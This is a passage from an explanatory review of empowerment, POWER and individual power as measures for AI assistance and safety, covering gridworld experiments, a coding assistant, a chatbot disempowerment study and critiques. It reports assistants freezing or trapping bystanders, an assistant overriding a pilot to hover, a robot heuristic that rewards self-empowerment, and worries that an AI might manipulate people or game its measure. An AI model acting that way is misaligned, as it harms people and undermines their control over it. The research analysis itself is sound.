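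Yang and colleagues measured empowerment three steps ahead. They calculated the bystander's loss as its empowerment alongside an assistant that acts at random minus its empowerment alongside the trained assistant, summed over the episode. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each level of assistant ability, and tested two kinds of assistant. One maximised the user's effective empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

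| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the two kinds of assistant is statistically significant only in the bottom two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant has less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. In other layouts, assistants occupied the bystander's goal, blocked a passage or left the bystander trapped in a corner.

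These rates show that helping one person can reduce another's empowerment, but not by how much, because the paper's definition counts even the smallest loss. The random assistant is also a debatable baseline, since it may block or free people by accident. Bystanders did no worse with empowerment-maximising assistants than with the random one in 44–73% of the layouts. The layouts weren't neutral either, because the generator placed boxes around the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander often had more to lose than to gain.

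The calculation also differs from the paper's definition of effective empowerment, which uses the policies that people and assistants actually follow. The published algorithm gives each first action equal weight and then moves everyone at random. This avoids the four-door problem, because the score counts the other directions a bystander could walk even if they always walk the same way. But the score measures only the situation the assistant has created, such as where the boxes are, and not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

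In a separate set of 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. To calculate the joint objective, the assistant had to know which actions the bystander could take, and this may be unrealistic with many bystanders.

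### Estimating POWER instead

POWER is no easier to measure than empowerment in a language-model agent. Researchers can calculate POWER exactly in a small MDP, as Turner and colleagues did for the dead end and the two pairs of states. In a larger gridworld, they can estimate it by drawing many random reward functions, finding the best policy for each and averaging the results. In 2022, Gladstone AI released POWERplay, a software package that does this and also handles some settings with several agents. In Gladstone's maze experiments, POWER was highest at nearby junctions for short-sighted agents and near the centre of the maze for far-sighted ones.

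Sampling reward functions is easy. For the dead end, where POWER is 1/2, a sample of 1,000 gives a typical error of 0.009. Finding the best policy for each reward function is harder because it requires a model of the environment. The plan from MATS rules out POWER because nobody has such a model (an MDP) for a language-model agent working on real websites.

A practical substitute is to give the agent many different tasks and average its scores. This is close to Turner and colleagues' suboptimal version of POWER, with the tasks as the distribution of goals. It is also roughly what Song and colleagues used to check EELMA. Measuring effective empowerment doesn't require anyone to write and grade tasks, but the evidence that it tracks capability comes from comparing it with scores on such tasks.

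### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined three risks: the AI distorts a user's picture of reality, the user hands over moral judgements to it, or the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. Language models then rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe, without using empowerment or POWER.

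The most common severe risk was the potential for distorting reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings they were checked against. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

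Sharma and colleagues used categories partly for practical reasons. For privacy, they worked from single conversations, which rarely show what a user did next and never show what would have happened if the user had acted differently. Their concept also differs from empowerment because it "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In one of their examples, a person asks an AI to draft a public comment about a development project, and the draft misstates the person's views. They count this person as disempowered, even though the person still had the capacity to write an accurate comment. They don't count someone with GPS as disempowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars, even though that person has lost a skill.

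## Should AI be built to maximise human empowerment?

Some researchers want to measure the empowerment of the people around an AI, rather than of the AI itself, and build the AI to keep it high. This is attractive because the AI would not need to know what anyone wants. But channel capacity counts control over things nobody cares about, and it can fall when people use their options. A newer measure, individual power, deals with the first problem, but only if someone supplies a list of possible human goals.

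The proposal responds to a worry that people could gradually lose power without any AI seizing it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that optimising AI systems for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment, in the everyday sense.

### Replacing Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics tell a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, looked for something similar that a robot could calculate. Robots at the time could not interpret a word like "harm", and even courts argue about what it covers. Language models are better at interpreting such words, but they have not settled the disagreement about what counts as harm.

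Salge and Polani use empowerment to capture the intention behind each of Asimov's laws. To protect a person, the robot keeps that person's empowerment high, because injury and death reduce what someone can do. Locking the person in a padded room would also reduce their empowerment. Instead of obeying the person, the robot lets their actions influence it. To protect itself, it maintains its own empowerment, which it would lose if it broke down.

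"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" demonstrates its three heuristics only in simple scenarios and does not offer them as a complete ethics for robots. The third heuristic, that the robot should maintain its own empowerment, also gives it a reason to gain power for itself, which people worried about power-seeking AI want to prevent.

Later projects focused on the person's empowerment, but replaced channel capacity with something easier to calculate. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues gave an assistant its ordinary reward plus a bonus for the diversity of final states a person could reach. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), discussed in the previous section, Vivek Myers and colleagues maximised the person's effective empowerment. Both groups worked mostly with gridworlds and simple video games.

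### Training a coding assistant

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of maximising human empowerment to language models that suggest code. In their view, a good assistant writes the obvious parts of a program and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the actual continuation was, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens.
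3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that much and stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next three tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 50%. The first two have a combined probability of 86%, so the assistant learns to write them and leave the third to the programmer.

A person's next token cannot carry more information about the future than the uncertainty in the token itself. Predictable text therefore has low effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. Unpredictable text can also have low empowerment. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program. The method finds text that is safe to hand over, but it does not measure whether the programmer ends up with more empowerment.

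In tests where another language model simulated the programmer, the method beat every alternative Ellis and colleagues tried, including assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens. With one small model, its success rate was more than double the best alternative's. In a study with 18 human programmers, 14 preferred the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the comparison assistant's.

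The human study is weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective. The comparison assistant had no special training, only a 20-token limit. It made 333 suggestions per person, against 208 for the empowerment assistant, and its suggestions were nearly twice as long. People may have preferred the empowerment assistant simply because it interrupted them less.

An assistant that helps someone finish a program may also teach them less. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well AI assistants support human agency, includes cases where students ask for guidance without the answer, and an assistant scores well if it helps them without revealing it. Beginners learn partly by writing predictable code, so an assistant that takes over this work could raise their empowerment over the next hour but lower it over the next year.

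### Is empowerment almost all we need?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes the most ambitious case for the objective in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He starts from the premise that options help with nearly any long-term goal, which is also the premise of the argument that AI will seek power. If so, an AI that secures options for people serves their long-term goals without having to learn what those goals are. This would be useful because human values are hard to specify and likely to change.

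Cannell claims that as the discount rate approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the plan that maximises a person's empowerment approaches the plan that best serves their values. An advanced AI will also need models of itself and of other agents, so making it altruistic would mostly mean calculating empowerment for someone else instead of for itself.

The claim of convergence in the limit is stronger than Turner and colleagues' theorems support, because the theorems allow exceptions. Tarsney's lottery is one counterexample, because empowerment gives the wrong ranking for anyone who wants only one outcome, however patient they are. Cannell accepts that the convergence fails for some people, such as someone who wants to die. He also accepts that an altruistic AI would initially gather power for itself, much as a selfish one would, so its early behaviour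 would not reveal whether it was altruistic.

In early experiments, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained assistants to increase the number of states another agent could reach. These assistants could help the other agent, but their behaviour depended on the horizon. Cannell reports that in a gridworld, an assistant opened a door for the other agent and, with a long enough horizon, moved aside to let it reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel, because entering it would temporarily reduce the other agent's options.

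Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised three doubts in a comment on Cannell's post. One is whether an AI would have a clear concept of empowerment that works outside familiar cases. Byrnes said that he has an everyday concept of empowerment but no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Cannell replied that designers would build the calculation of empowerment into the AI's objective, so the AI would not have to learn the concept from examples.

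Training might also fail to produce the intended motive. An AI that found human helplessness unpleasant might help people, but it might also avoid thinking about them or stop counting them as people. Cannell answered that the post did not claim to solve this problem, and that anyone building a selfish AI would face it too. That may be true, but an altruistic AI that missed its intended target could be dangerous to everyone, whereas a selfish one that did so would disappoint its designer.

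Byrnes's third doubt, which he credits to Charlie Steiner, is that maximum empowerment would be a bad outcome even if the AI pursued it perfectly.

### Saving options and spending them

People give up options to get things they want. Suppose you have a voucher for any one of seven meals. Counting the choice to keep it, you have eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment. Once you eat, the voucher gives you none. An AI built only to maximise your empowerment would prefer that you never use the voucher, or even want to. Steiner and Byrnes fear that a powerful AI would therefore persuade or alter people until they wanted power for its own sake.

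Another commenter on Cannell's post gave the examples of tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. The commenter also cited an experiment by Du and colleagues in which an assistant helped a pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When the empowerment bonus carried too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

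Cannell replied that the game was too short. If fuel were limited and the crew had years of life ahead of them, landing safely would preserve more options than hovering. This is a good answer for that example, but the assistant would be landing to save fuel, so it would agree with the pilot only by coincidence. It would still work against a pilot who wanted to land somewhere with no way to take off again.

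Cannell's main answer is that empowerment would represent only the long-term part of what people want, hence the "almost" in his title. The AI would separately learn their short-term wishes, which he considers easier to learn. It would also have to preserve each person's identity, which would limit how far it could alter them. He also argues that an AI more capable than humans would have less reason to brainwash them into becoming better earners, because it could create wealth for them more efficiently itself.

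These additions make the proposal more plausible, but they bring back some of the work it was meant to avoid. Designers would have to specify what people enjoy, how they weigh the present against the future, and which changes to a person are acceptable. In a later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell suggested instead that the AI maximise people's empowerment at a set date. If that date were 2048, the AI would have no reason to influence how people used their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the incentive to stop people from ever using it up. But the AI would still have a reason to discourage this before 2048.

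### Control over things nobody cares about

Even someone who only wanted to keep their options open could do badly under an empowerment-maximising AI. A commenter on Cannell's post imagined a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no way to use it for anything they wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues support this worry with a proof, using a simpler example. A person stands in a hub with four rooms, and entering each room fulfils a different possible goal. There is also a board of seven on/off switches that don't affect any goal. At each step the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can either make the switches work, which blocks the rooms, or open the rooms, which freezes the switches.

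With the switches working, the person has eight distinct choices at each step (seven switches or waiting). Over three steps this gives 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the switches and blocks every goal.

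This calculation uses the closed-loop version of empowerment, which counts whole paths. The table also includes calculations for the 2005 version, which counts endpoints, and for POWER. The POWER figures assume that the discount rate is near 1 and that play continues after the third step.

| Measure | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, counting paths | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, counting endpoints | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
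| POWER, independent uniform reward for every state | 128/129 | 5/6 |
| POWER, uniform reward for each location only | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Goals the person can attain | none of 4 | all 4 |

POWER gives the same wrong ranking when every state has its own random reward. The switches have 128 settings, and the best of 128 random draws averages 128/129, while the hub and four rooms offer only five draws. POWER gives the right ranking if rewards depend on the person's location and not on the switches, or if they are concentrated on the four goals.

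A similar fix works for empowerment. If the sensor registers only the person's location, the switches contribute nothing, so the score for that interface falls from 9 bits to zero. As in the Dreamland example, the modeller has to decide which states to treat as alike.

In the example, the assistant must choose between switches and rooms. If it could enable both, it would, since that allows even more paths. The danger arises when increasing one kind of control reduces another, and it grows with the horizon. Over ten steps, the switches would score 30 bits and the rooms 5.36. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments are full of such switches, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

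### Individual power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham put goals back into the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They start with a list of possible goals, each of which is a condition the world might satisfy. For each goal g, the AI predicts how a person would act if they were pursuing it, and calculates C(g), the probability that they would attain it, with a discount for delay. A person's individual power is then:

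I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where the sum runs over all the goals on the list.

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. Someone who can attain either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of individual power. If ζ were 1, someone with a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals they chose would also have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham think certainty should count for more, so they require ζ to be greater than 1 and suggest 2, which lowers the second person's power to zero.

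In the switch example, the person has 2 bits when the rooms are open, because they can achieve any of four goals. When the rooms are closed, every C(g) is zero and the logarithm falls to minus infinity. *A Fair Objective* prevents this by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, so the score never goes below zero.

The AI's objective also has to combine different people's scores. A simple sum could let an assistant help its user at a bystander's expense, as in the previous section. Heitzig and Potham instead use a total that gives more weight to people with little power: −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ (xi) means a stronger aversion to inequality. With ξ at 1, the total is 1 if two people have 2 bits each, and −0.09 if one has 4 bits and the other has none.

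They argue that an AI with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They base this on stylised situations and leave testing to a companion paper.

### How individual power relates to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that events take, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that:

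B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to path ≤ empowerment

B is a minimum calculated from individual power, and it rises as individual power rises. The three-step proof assumes that no path satisfies two goals at once and that the observer initially considers every goal equally likely.

1. The observer guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal came true. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and a result called Fano's inequality converts its error rate into a minimum amount of information.
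2. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the path can't reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit.
3. Empowerment is the most that any behaviour could transmit, so the person's actual behaviour can't transmit more.

High individual power therefore guarantees some empowerment. The guarantee comes from B, however, and individual power can be larger than empowerment. *A Fair Objective* proves that individual power is always at least as large as empowerment in one-step cases with a fully rational person and ζ = 1.

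The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. The switches show that empowerment can be high when goal revelation is zero. Goal revelation can also be high when nobody gets what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals, attains the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a recognisable way, so that goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the rewiring learns just as much, but the person never succeeds. Real people would notice and adapt, so this result holds only until they do.

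Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how the measures compare in ordinary cases. In every state a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of them a goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274, while individual power was 1.228.

The state with the most goal revelation also had the most empowerment in 57.8% of the environments and the most individual power in 41.8%. With 50 states, chance agreement would be 2%, although the paper compares the first figure to a coin flip. Disagreements between goal revelation and empowerment were also mild, since the state with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, above 98% of states for empowerment. But the simulation had no irrelevant switches and no rewired controls, so it left out the cases in which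 maximising empowerment does the most harm.

### What individual power requires

Individual power depends mostly on which goals are listed. If every state in the switch example counted as a separate goal, a person could attain 64 goals within three steps when the switches work and 5 when the rooms are open. Without discounting, individual power would be 6 bits and 2.32 bits, the same as the endpoint scores in the table, and would be wrong in the same way.

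Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the AI would not need to know any particular person's goals. But an AI would have no direct reason to protect a goal missing from the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI could game the measure if it had any influence over the list.

The AI also needs a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. A realistic model has the advantage of leaving out options that people could never find. Channel capacity includes these options. Cannell observes, for example, that a certain string of characters would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if you typed it now. However, if the model understates people's abilities, the AI may assign no value to options they could have learned to use.

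For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs no such model. It compares how often people achieve their goal with how often they would by chance. If there are four possible goals and each interaction satisfies one of them, chance success is 25%. If people succeed 90% of the time, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. Someone must still record what each person was trying to do. The check is only for monitoring, because training an AI to improve the score would give it an incentive to corrupt the measurement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power would be a safe objective on its own.
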